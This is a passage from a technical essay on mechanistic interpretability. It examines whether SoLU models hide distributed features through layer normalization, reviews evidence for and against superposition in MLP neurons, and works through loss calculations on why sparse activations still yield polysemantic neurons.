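Removing one neuron at a time can hardly detect a feature spread over many. Suppose that 64 neurons together raise the logit of the correct next token by 2, which lifts its probability from 10% to 45%. Removing all 64 would increase the loss by 1.51 nats, but removing one would increase it by only 0.017. Each neuron would therefore look unimportant even though the feature is crucial to the prediction. The missing cluster is evidence against a version of the hypothesis in which a few weak neurons each carry a lot of information, but it is very little evidence for or against widely spread features.

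Choosing the lowest 10% of activations at each position also excluded the neurons most likely to carry hidden features. Feature B's 64 neurons have tiny activations compared with those neurons reach elsewhere, but they are the 64 most active in the layer at that token, so the lowest 10% would contain only inactive neurons. Repeating the experiment with all activations fixes this problem but still removes neurons one at a time.

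The comparison of ratios has a different flaw. Layer normalization subtracts the mean, so the average over neurons is zero at every position before the learned scale and shift. If the researchers averaged over neurons, their ratio could not measure how much the vector had grown. A position where no activation is far above the mean almost has to have a small standard deviation, because SoLU outputs have so little room below zero, and normalization must enlarge such a vector more than most. Finding no difference therefore suggests that the measure was insensitive, or that the increase in loss, the other part of the score, determined which positions scored highest.

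It is also unclear which layer normalization the study measured. The model has one before the MLP layer, one directly after SoLU and one before the final prediction, and only the one directly after SoLU could restore what SoLU has suppressed. The write-up refers to the "MLP-block LayerNorm" and to activations "between the MLP and before the subsequent LayerNorm", but its introduction describes normalization as scaling the residual stream. The study used TransformerLens, but the write-up never uses that library's label "mid", which would have made clear which normalization was meant.

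For these reasons, and because the study covered one small model and a limited set of prompts, its null result should hardly change anyone's view of smuggling.

### Removing layer normalization from trained models

No published study appears to have trained sparse autoencoders on a SoLU model to look for hidden features, or to have repeated the left/right experiment on a sample of neurons. But several groups have since removed layer normalization from trained transformers, which is a more direct way to test its effects.

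Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation at each token with a constant, its average over sample texts. Doing this to all the normalizations of GPT-2 Small at once broke the model beyond repair, but replacing a few at a time and fine-tuning after each step worked. The final model had a loss of 2.90 on the Pile, compared with 2.85 for a copy that had the same fine-tuning and kept its normalizations. Heimersheim estimates that this difference is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. The procedure took about two hours on one GPU.

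Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. A small gap in loss remained no matter how long they fine-tuned, so per-token normalization seems to contribute something that training cannot replace.

They traced part of this to confidence neurons, a few neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but push all the logits in about the same direction. These neurons depend on the final layer normalization to affect the prediction's confidence. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of the three strongest ones raised the loss. In the version without layer normalization, ablating them had no effect, and the model had become overconfident. Fixing the scale factor can therefore expose a function that depends on the factor varying, as a test of smuggling must.

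These results do not settle whether smuggling happens. GPT-2 lacks the extra normalization of SoLU models, which, as Heimersheim points out, serves a different purpose and hinders interpretation in an unrelated way. A constant is also a good replacement for the standard deviation of GPT-2's residual stream, because it varies little between tokens, apart from the first token of a text and the markers that separate texts. In a SoLU layer, the standard deviation could easily vary by a factor of 60 or more, as it did between features A and B.

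A more recent method makes the replacement gradually. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, start training with ordinary normalization and then blend in a fixed linear map. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, the idea is

output = g · LN(x) + (1 − g) · c · x

The gate g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training, and c is a constant chosen so that the two terms match as closely as possible when the blending begins. Replacing all the normalizations except the final one raised the loss by about 0.7–1.5% in models with 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories.

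This method would suit a SoLU model well because it keeps normalization early in training, when it may be most needed for stability, and removes it later. The constant c minimizes a squared error, so it depends mostly on tokens with large activations. If half the tokens contained only feature A and half only feature B, c would be about 5. A would keep its normal size, but B would reach W_out with a length of 0.08 instead of 4.9.

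*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing normalization with tanh(αx), which performs as well or better in its experiments. This function can restore suppressed features even though it acts on each coordinate separately, because tanh levels off at 1. With α = 300, it would turn A's activation of 9.15 into 1 and each of B's activations of 0.002 into 0.53. Unlike layer normalization, it would then restore distributed features even when a strong neuron is active. Using a model with tanh as the control instead would therefore be misleading if the model learned a large α.

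### An experiment that would decide the question

A test has to determine whether the small activations carry distributed features that the model uses, carry neuron-aligned features at moderate strength, or are noise. The second case can arise because, in a wide layer, SoLU also shrinks the output of a single, moderately active neuron.

Nanda's small SoLU models would be a good place to begin, since they are public and have at most about a tenth as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. The experiment could go as follows:

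1. Record the scale factor after SoLU at every token of a large text sample, and call the tokens with high factors quiet. If the distribution has two peaks, the dividing line belongs between them.
2. At each quiet token, replace the normalized vector with one from another quiet token, chosen at random, and measure the change in loss. The swap preserves the typical size and content of these vectors but destroys whatever was specific to the token.
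3. Repeat the swap, but leave the five most active neurons at each quiet token as they were.
4. Cap the scale factor at the dividing line, so that normalization works as before at other tokens but can no longer fully enlarge the quiet ones. Introduce the cap gradually while fine-tuning, and give an uncapped copy the same fine-tuning.

| | Distributed features | Moderate neuron-aligned features | Noise |
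|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping whole vectors | Loss rises | Loss rises | Almost no change |
| Keeping the five most active neurons | Most of the rise remains | Most of the rise disappears | Almost no change |
| Capping and fine-tuning | Loss stays higher, or the features become visible before normalization | Loss mostly recovers | Loss recovers |

The swaps test for information without changing the weights, and they avoid the main weakness of the hackathon study because they act on many neurons at once. The choice to keep five neurons is arbitrary, and it would be better to try a range and plot how the loss falls as the number increases.

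In the last row, a neuron-aligned feature can easily compensate for the cap, since raising its pre-activation from 4 to 6 makes the output before normalization about ten times larger. Compensating is harder for a distributed feature. With the factor capped at 10, feature B would need pre-activations of nearly 5 on each of its 64 neurons, instead of 1.25, to regain its former effect. It would then suppress other features much more strongly, and its activations before normalization would be about 30 times larger, so researchers would be more likely to notice it.

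The fine-tuning step also needs a second control, because removing normalization from GPT-2 left a lasting performance gap even though GPT-2 doesn't use SoLU. The researchers should train a GeLU model with the same extra normalization and cap that normalization too, at a level that affects the same share of tokens. The SoLU model's drop in performance would be evidence of smuggling only if it were larger than the control's.

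A sparse autoencoder trained on the normalized activations could then identify the hidden features. If smuggling occurs, it should find features that span many neurons and are active mainly at tokens whose activations are small before normalization. Removing such a feature from all its neurons together should also raise the loss. Researchers could also read the snippets for these features, as in the study of the left/right neuron, but without knowing whether each snippet came from before or after normalization.

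The main risk is that the smallest models hide few features in small activations. In Anthropic's experiments, SoLU without normalization reduced performance more in larger models, so a null result in a one-layer model might not hold for larger ones. Training the same small models with SoLU alone would show whether removing normalization causes a performance loss that smuggling could explain. The experiment should use the largest models for which researchers can run all the controls.

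## Does the recovered performance show that models need superposition?

In 2022, many interpretability researchers treated superposition as the default explanation for polysemantic neurons, although Elhage and colleagues noted that there was little evidence for it. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed distributed features and recovered once layer normalization could let those features through. Elhage and colleagues called this the "first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for the hypothesis. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a commentary on LessWrong, went further and called polysemanticity "so useful that it's unavoidable".

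The argument has five steps:

1. SoLU suppresses distributed features.
2. That suppression made the models predict worse.
3. Layer normalization lets the distributed features through again.
4. Performance then returns.
5. So the models need distributed features, because they have more features than neurons.

Performance did recover, to within the equivalent of about a 5% difference in model size. Layer normalization can also let distributed features through, but the only direct evidence that this happens in trained models is the left/right neuron, which would look much the same if the normalization were amplifying noise. The argument is weaker on what caused the original drop in performance and on whether a need for distributed features implies superposition.

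### Many neurons active at once

SoLU also suppresses features that have their own neurons when many of them are active together. A model without any superposition could therefore perform worse with SoLU if it normally uses many neurons per token.

Ordinary models seem to do so. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a research group measured how many neurons 23 open models need. The group zeroed the weakest activations at each token and looked for the smallest share it could keep without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000. That averages nearly 800 of the 2,048 neurons in each of its 18 layers.

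Suppose 800 neurons in such a layer have a pre-activation of 4 and the rest are at zero. GeLU would output 4 for each active neuron, but SoLU would output only 0.005, giving the whole vector a length of 0.14. Layer normalization with ε at 10⁻⁵ would bring the length back to 27. These figures are a new calculation, and they are the same whether the 800 neurons represent a few distributed features or 800 separate ones. Both the loss and the recovery could therefore occur without superposition.

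A defender of the argument can reply that Gemma was trained without any pressure to use few neurons, and that the group did not retrain it after removing activations. A model trained with SoLU from the start might learn to work with far fewer neurons. But nobody has measured how much such a restriction would reduce the performance of a model whose features all had their own neurons, so we can't tell how much of SoLU's penalty the restriction explains.

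### A problem of scale and training

The other rival explanation was that SoLU's small outputs make a network hard to train, which was the designers' first reason for adding layer normalization. At the start of training, a layer's pre-activations are more or less random. If a layer has 2,048 of them, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the typical (root-mean-square) output of a neuron is about 0.65 with GeLU and 0.002 with SoLU. The SoLU layer then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The gradients for W_out are proportional to the neurons' outputs, so they start several hundred times smaller than with GeLU.

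SoLU's initial outputs shrink in proportion to the number of neurons that share a softmax. This need not stop training, because common optimizers rescale gradients and the network can learn larger weights, but it could slow training or lead to a worse solution. Elhage and colleagues found that SoLU alone hurt larger models more, which the training explanation also predicts.

The NormFormer results don't rule this explanation out. The same normalization helped GeLU models much less than it helped SoLU models, but GeLU doesn't shrink its outputs in this way, so we can infer little about how much normalization helps a SoLU model from how much it helps a GeLU model. For the same reason, the unreported loss of the 16-layer model with normalization but no SoLU would not show whether the explanation is right.

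A better control would be the method of Kanavalau and colleagues, which gradually replaces normalization with a constant factor during training. If normalization only helps the network train, the finished model should do nearly as well without it. If the model relies on normalization to enlarge small activations at particular tokens, the loss should rise and stay higher, by more than in a GeLU model treated the same way.

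Using a constant from the beginning would be simpler but less informative. A factor of 400 would give a SoLU layer outputs of normal size at first, but later it would turn a single strong output of 9 into 3,600. If that model trained badly, the scale of its outputs could again be the reason.

### From distributed features to superposition

Even if both rival explanations are wrong and the models do need distributed features, it doesn't directly follow that they need superposition, because features can lie off the neurons' axes without outnumbering the neurons.

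There is a good reply to this objection, however. Elhage and colleagues trained their SoLU models from scratch, so a model with enough neurons could have learned to give each feature its own neuron. SoLU favors this arrangement, and the model would have lost no performance by adopting it. If the models still performed worse, the likely reason is that they had too many features for their neurons. This is the most persuasive part of the case for superposition, but it assumes that training can find the aligned arrangement and that SoLU then lets aligned features work together.

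An experiment with artificial data could test both. One could train a small SoLU network without normalization on data that has fewer features than the network has neurons, with many features present at once. Superposition would be unnecessary, so any performance penalty would have to come from training difficulties or from the suppression of simultaneous activity. No one appears to have run this experiment.

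### The case that neurons were readable all along

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the observation that most neurons respond to unrelated things, which had made superposition seem necessary. The broadest challenge came in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had helped establish the older view as one of the researchers behind the original account of superposition in an image model.

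That account rested on a circuit in InceptionV1, in which a car feature appeared to spread over several unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He also retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A single neuron in a smaller version might cover many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. Elhage and colleagues had seen SoLU neurons split in much the same way in larger models.

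Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and acquires related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things.

For language models, his main figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its neurons have a gate, which multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

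hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · r) × (uᵢ · r)

SiLU is a smooth function close to GeLU, and gᵢ and uᵢ are two sets of input weights. The second factor can be negative, so the output can be a large positive or a large negative number. Cammarata therefore treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

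He calls these audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how far down the activation range one looks. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The estimate depends on judging whether such things are related, and people easily find connections between two things after the fact. A useful check would be to mix meanings from different neurons at random and see whether blinded judges could tell these mixtures from the meanings of real neurons.

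### Measuring what neurons do

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid relying on whether texts look alike. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts.

They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each token, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer and raised the loss by 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is among its highest or lowest 3%.

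To find out what a neuron does, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output in different contexts. They grouped these small circuits into modes, each with a distinct function. Most neurons had a single mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

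- A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these for the real ones undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be undone.
- Agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

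These tests are a much stricter check on an explanation than the two-minute inspection of SoLU neurons was, although telling texts that activate a neuron from random ones is fairly easy. Telling them from closely related texts that don't activate it would be harder. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions that a short description can capture.

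In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic approached the question by examining what neurons output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so texts that seem unrelated may activate it because the same output is appropriate for each. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not include the name.

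In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is strong evidence against the idea that most neurons contribute a mix of unrelated concepts, at least in amounts large enough for the method to detect. It is weaker evidence against features spread over many neurons, because each neuron's share of such a feature might be too small to detect next to its main contribution.

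Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Facts can thus be distributed across neurons and still be interpretable. For example, a model might recall a person's profession through neurons for the person's country, era and field, without needing a hidden direction that encodes the fact itself. SoLU would suppress this kind of combination too, because several neurons have to be active together.

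Another way to judge neurons is to compare them with the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues did this for circuit tracing, the search for a small set of components that together explain a behavior. They found that neurons were as sparse a basis as the features when they used the neurons' activations rather than the layer's output, which has no privileged axes. Circuits made of neurons should need many more components if neurons were arbitrary mixtures and the autoencoder's features were the network's real units. But a circuit can be small without each of its neurons having one meaning, and neurons could match the features partly because autoencoders are imperfect.

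### Why superposition might stop at the residual stream

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors gave a theoretical reason to expect readable neurons. She thinks models at or near full capacity compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

The residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 Small, 12 MLP layers with a total of 36,864 neurons write to a stream of only 768 numbers, and that stream also carries the tokens and the output of the attention layers. Linsefors argues that if the neurons used superposition too, there would be too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. She also cites results from VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components, in which MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons.

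This last piece of evidence depends on VPD finding all the components that matter, and the other arguments are about what would be efficient rather than what trained models do. The toy experiment in which 40 neurons computed the absolute values of 100 features shows that neurons can compute in superposition. But that network received each feature on its own input, so it had only one source of interference. A transformer's MLP layer would have to read features that already overlap in the residual stream, which is the situation Linsefors considers too noisy.

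### Problems with the new evidence

In their removal experiment, Tigges and colleagues left each layer's shared expert, which processes every token, intact. When inneratom-ai also counted the shared expert's neurons, the proportion of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced that proportion to 12% for the same increase in loss.

Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without experts). So even if each neuron is easy to describe, a complete explanation of one prediction may involve hundreds of thousands of them.

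Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons only receive the tokens that the router sends. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group has not yet repeated the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends less on the token.

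A 2.9% rise in loss is not obviously small, either. If the model's loss were about 2 nats, the rise would be 0.058 nats. The SoLU comparison gives a rough conversion of 0.01 nats to 5% of model size, so this rise is like making the model roughly a quarter smaller. That is not far below the penalty that SoLU's designers considered major. The conversion comes from models trained in 2022, so it only indicates the order of magnitude, but it suggests that weak activations together contribute a fair amount to the model's performance.

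The results could also depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the LessWrong author testingthewaters, calls for tests on randomized patterns that a model must learn from its prompt, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Interpretability is most useful in unfamiliar situations like these, where a neuron might behave differently from its description.

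Other researchers still find several meanings per neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break the texts that activate a neuron into simple conditions and group these by meaning. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, it found about five groups per neuron. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata, who would expect several related meanings. Two groups of conditions can also look different and still lead to the same output. But the result shows how much the answer depends on the definition of a meaning.

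### What still supports superposition

The toy models show that gradient descent can produce superposition, though only under favorable conditions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that most such studies used sparse features that occur independently. Features of real text are often correlated. If correlated features tend to share neurons, a network in superposition might contain neurons like those Cammarata describes, each with several related meanings. This is speculative, but it means that related meanings on a neuron do not by themselves rule out superposition.

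Dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, provides evidence from a trained language model, since the features that Bricken and colleagues extracted scored far higher for interpretability than the model's neurons. Cammarata replies that the tools of 2023 were too weak to explain neurons, noting that an automated study he started at OpenAI that year found only about 1.7% of them interpretable even by its most generous measure. Better tools could explain why neurons now score higher, but not why features outscored neurons under the same rubric. However, an autoencoder's training rewards sparse activations, which may make its features easier to label whether or not they are the units that the model uses.

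The most direct evidence of superposition in a trained transformer comes from Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, then looked for interference weights, which are connections that exist only because the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

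The simplest case is the direct path from an input token to the prediction of the next one. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so this path has nearly 17 million connections, and they all pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The model therefore can't set each connection independently. The strongest connection from the token "IN" favors "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse.

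The researchers also expanded the rest of the model into such connections and measured how much each affected the output. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Even so, the connections that helped outnumbered the original model's parameters.

The study shows that compression can have harmful side effects in a trained transformer, but it found them in the residual stream, where Linsefors expects them. Turner and colleagues assumed that MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic and replaced them with learned features before the analysis, so the result doesn't show that the neurons are in superposition. It also comes from a tiny model whose loss was still falling when training stopped.

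### What each view implies for SoLU

If MLP neurons are in superposition, it remains plausible, as Elhage and colleagues propose, that SoLU alone forces the model to give up features and that layer normalization lets it keep them in a form that is harder to see. The evidence would still be circumstantial until someone ruled out training problems and the suppression of neurons that each have their own feature as other explanations.

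If ordinary neurons are already readable, the SoLU results need a different interpretation. The one below is inference, since none of the 2026 studies tested SoLU models.

The 35% baseline might then reflect the evaluation method rather than the neurons. Evaluators had two minutes, saw only the inputs, and would probably have rejected the "John" neuron, whose texts mix computer security with scripture. The small size of the early models is a less likely reason, because the baseline stayed near 35% from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. But newer models also have gated neurons and were trained on much more data, and either change could have made neurons cleaner. Applying the methods of Tigges and colleagues to Nanda's small GeLU models would help separate these explanations. If most of those neurons had one main function, the evaluation method would be the likely cause of the low baseline.

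The rise from 35% to 60% would still need an explanation, since evaluators used the same method for both kinds of model. Part of the rise could come from SoLU making weaker responses look fainter. That could hide the related meanings a neuron picks up as it generalizes, so the Titanic neuron would seem to respond only to the Titanic.

SoLU's designers worried that some features might be harder to study in SoLU models than in ordinary ones, and that worry would also become more serious. In an ordinary MLP layer, nothing rescales an activation before W_out, so a weak activation usually has a weak effect. The results of Tigges and colleagues fit this and justify paying most attention to strong activations. In a SoLU model, an activation's size before normalization is a poor guide to its effect. The extra normalization may therefore have allowed features to go unnoticed in weak activations that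 would usually matter little in an ordinary model.

A variation on the removal experiment could test this without retraining. Researchers could remove the weakest 90% of a SoLU model's pre-normalization activations in two ways, once by ranking the neurons separately at each token and once by applying a single cutoff to the whole text. The single cutoff would remove nearly all the activations at tokens where they are all small. If it raised the loss much more than the separate rankings did, and the difference were greater than in a matching GeLU model, small activations would matter in SoLU models in a way they don't in ordinary ones. The test would not show whether those activations represent distributed features.

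## Why sparse activations do not guarantee one meaning per neuron

SoLU only discourages neurons from being active together. A stricter rule would let just one neuron in the layer fire at each token, leaving no weak activations for normalization to enlarge. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported the results of training language models under such a rule at Anthropic. The rule eliminated superposition, because a layer with one active neuron cannot represent a feature as a pattern over several, but individual neurons still responded to more than one feature.

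The result ended Anthropic's attempt to get monosemantic neurons by changing the architecture. Bricken and colleagues had expected such a change to work but to reduce performance a lot, and they thought the resulting models would be useful for research even if they were impractical to deploy. After several attempts to make activations sparse during training, they concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable". They describe the experiments in a few sentences, without model sizes, losses or examples of neurons, so their case rests mainly on their explanation of the result.

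### Why a neuron can gain from ambiguity

The argument concerns cross-entropy, the standard language model loss. Suppose every input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and learns one set of token probabilities for each state.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present. Otherwise three tokens are equally likely, so the average loss is ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether or not it fires, so the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though a single neuron leaves no room for superposition.

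The same calculation works for N features and a neuron that fires on m of them:

loss = (m/N) · ln m + ((N − m)/N) · ln(N − m)

The loss is lowest at m = N/2. With 100 features, a model without the neuron has a loss of 4.61. A neuron for one feature lowers this to 4.55, and a neuron for 50 features lowers it to 3.91, an improvement about 12 times as large.

The improvement equals the information in the neuron's on/off state:

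gain = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q), where q = m/N

If the features differ in frequency, q is the total probability of those the neuron fires on, and the best value is still one half. A neuron could therefore reach this value by firing on a single feature that is present on half of all inputs. But most features of language are far rarer, so a neuron that detects only one of them is almost always off and carries little information.

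Bricken and colleagues extend this reasoning to a whole layer in which one neuron fires at a time. Having a neuron represent several features can still lower the loss on the inputs where it fires. They conclude that cross-entropy training will generally lead models to represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features unambiguously.

### A higher share is still possible

This conclusion rules out fully monosemantic language models. SoLU's designers claimed only that it increases the share of interpretable neurons, which the argument allows. Limiting how many neurons fire does remove one of the reasons for mixing features. The table below gives new calculations for the same four features and two neurons.

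| Rule | An arrangement with the lowest loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons may fire together | One fires on A and B, the other on A and C | 0 |
| At most one may fire | One fires on A, the other on B | 0.35 |
| Exactly one must fire | One fires on A and B, the other on C and D | 0.69 |

If both neurons can fire at once, they form a code that identifies every feature, and both are polysemantic. If at most one can fire, giving A and B one neuron each, with neither firing for C or D, is as good as any other arrangement. If exactly one must fire on every input, mixing features within a neuron is again the best choice.

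The share of neurons with only one feature also depends on how many features there are. Suppose exactly one of 100 neurons fires on each input, and feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the tenth most common feature is a tenth as frequent as the most common. With 10,000 features, the loss is lowest when about 13 neurons have one feature each and the other 87 share the rest. With 200 features, about 40 neurons have one feature each. With 100 features or fewer, every feature can have its own neuron, so mixing features doesn't lower the loss. The argument therefore assumes that there are more features than neurons, as the case for superposition does.

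The one-neuron rule may also create much of this shortage. The toy features never occur together, but a real token can be German, plural and part of a headline at once. If only one neuron can fire, the layer must either ignore some of these properties or treat each combination as a separate case, and ten independent yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations. A layer where ten neurons can fire together needs only one neuron per property. So the experiments show that extreme sparsity does not guarantee one meaning per neuron, but they are weaker evidence about milder forms such as SoLU.

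### Broad concepts or arbitrary mixtures

Each toy feature predicts a different token, so the neuron does equally well with any pair, but real features often make overlapping predictions. Suppose A is followed by token *a* 80% of the time and by *b* 20% of the time, while B has the reverse pattern. C and D follow the same patterns with tokens *c* and *d*. The middle column gives the loss when the neuron is the model's only source of information. The last column gives the loss when another part of the model already distinguishes the pair A and B from the pair C and D.

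| The neuron fires on | Neuron alone | Other parts separate the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A only | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 1.19 | 0.50 |

A model that could always identify which feature was present would have a loss of 0.50. On its own, the neuron has the lowest loss when it groups the two features with similar predictions, while grouping an unrelated pair gives a higher loss than representing a single feature. Neurons trained to reduce this loss would represent broad concepts, like the neurons with several related meanings that researchers have recently described in current models.

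The order reverses if the rest of the model already separates the pairs. A neuron for A and B then adds no information, while a neuron for A and C provides the missing distinction. Both situations should occur in a transformer, because the residual stream carries the current token and the output of attention past the MLP layer. Cross-entropy can therefore favour neurons that represent either broad concepts or unrelated mixtures.

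Bricken and colleagues give an example that looks like the second kind. In their ordinary one-layer model, a neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which other parts of a model could easily tell apart. But that model wasn't limited to one active neuron, so the example doesn't show what the neurons in the restricted models had in common. Examining a sample of those neurons would help determine whether the restricted models had failed or had only learned broader categories than the researchers were looking for.

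### Why squared error behaves differently

Suppose the four-feature model had to minimize squared error instead, measured between its predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. A group of m equally likely tokens then has an average error of 1 − 1/m. Weighting the two groups by their frequency gives

loss = (m/N) · (1 − 1/m) + ((N − m)/N) · (1 − 1/(N − m)) = (N − 2)/N

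Under squared error, m cancels out of the total loss, so with four features the loss is 0.5 whether the neuron fires on one feature or two. Cross-entropy for a group of m tokens is ln m, which keeps growing with m, while squared error never exceeds 1. Breaking up large groups therefore lowers cross-entropy. If errors on inputs with A count twice as much as errors on other inputs, the lowest possible squared-error loss is 0.5 for a neuron that fires only on A and about 0.58 for one that fires on A and B, so the monosemantic neuron now has the lower loss.

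The same can be true of trained networks. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated 512 features, with about eight active at a time, and randomly compressed them into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features by minimizing squared error. A neuron counted as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed response to all the features.

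Changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one such neuron each and five had two. Starting the neurons' biases at about −1 instead of zero produced mostly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested. Even these networks still had about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, which together raised every output slightly in proportion to its input.

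The more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons, but a slightly lower loss with more than 512, enough for every feature to have its own neuron. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. Most of their networks had more neurons than they needed, so the four-feature calculation can't fully explain the equal losses. The experiments show that the path training takes can determine which of several equally good solutions a network reaches, at least for this kind of task. The group also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

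### Moving to sparse autoencoders

Language models have to predict tokens, and they train on cross-entropy. A network that only reconstructs another model's activations can use squared error, which is one reason the difference mattered to Bricken and colleagues. They left the language model alone and trained sparse autoencoders on its 512 MLP neurons. For an activation vector x, an autoencoder computes

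fᵢ = ReLU(W_e · (x − b_d) + b_e)ᵢ

x ≈ b_d + Σ fᵢ · dᵢ

Each fᵢ is the strength of one learned feature, and dᵢ is its direction. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, which keeps most of them at zero. The researchers used 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They avoided some stronger decoding methods because these might recover features that the language model cannot read. An autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at reading features as the model is.

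Squared error does not make the learned features monosemantic either. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that an autoencoder with too few features, or too few allowed to be active at once, can reconstruct better by merging concepts that occur together. In their smallest case, two learned features have to cover three concepts, i, j and k. One feature represents k, and the other can represent either j alone or i and j together. The combined feature gives a lower error if

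P(i and j both present) > P(j present without i)

Suppose j is present on 10% of inputs and i is present on 70% of those inputs. The combined feature then lowers the expected error by 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04. This result depends on how often the concepts occur together, which can be high even if they are uncorrelated. The derivation assumes that concepts are perpendicular directions and are either present or absent, so real autoencoders may not follow the inequality exactly.

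The four-feature example, in which squared error was the same with or without mixing, contained only features that never occur together. When features do occur together, mixing them can be the better solution. But the resulting mixtures combine concepts that often appear side by side, which a person may well recognize as related.

Measuring the trade-off in practice is hard. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine common scores for autoencoders, reasoning that a good score should show less polysemanticity as the limits on error and active features loosen, but none clearly did. On one set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma, a score in which a language model judges explanations moved the wrong way in 89% of comparisons. The scores may still be sound, because looser limits only make cleaner features possible, and training may not find them.

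### Constraining the weights

Barez and colleagues take SoLU to show that the whole network should be constrained, and they present weight-sparse training as a way to do that. This conclusion makes sense if SoLU's problem is that layer normalization lets features back in. It fits the one-neuron models less well, because their neurons were polysemantic even though the constraint held, so closing every route around it wouldn't have helped.

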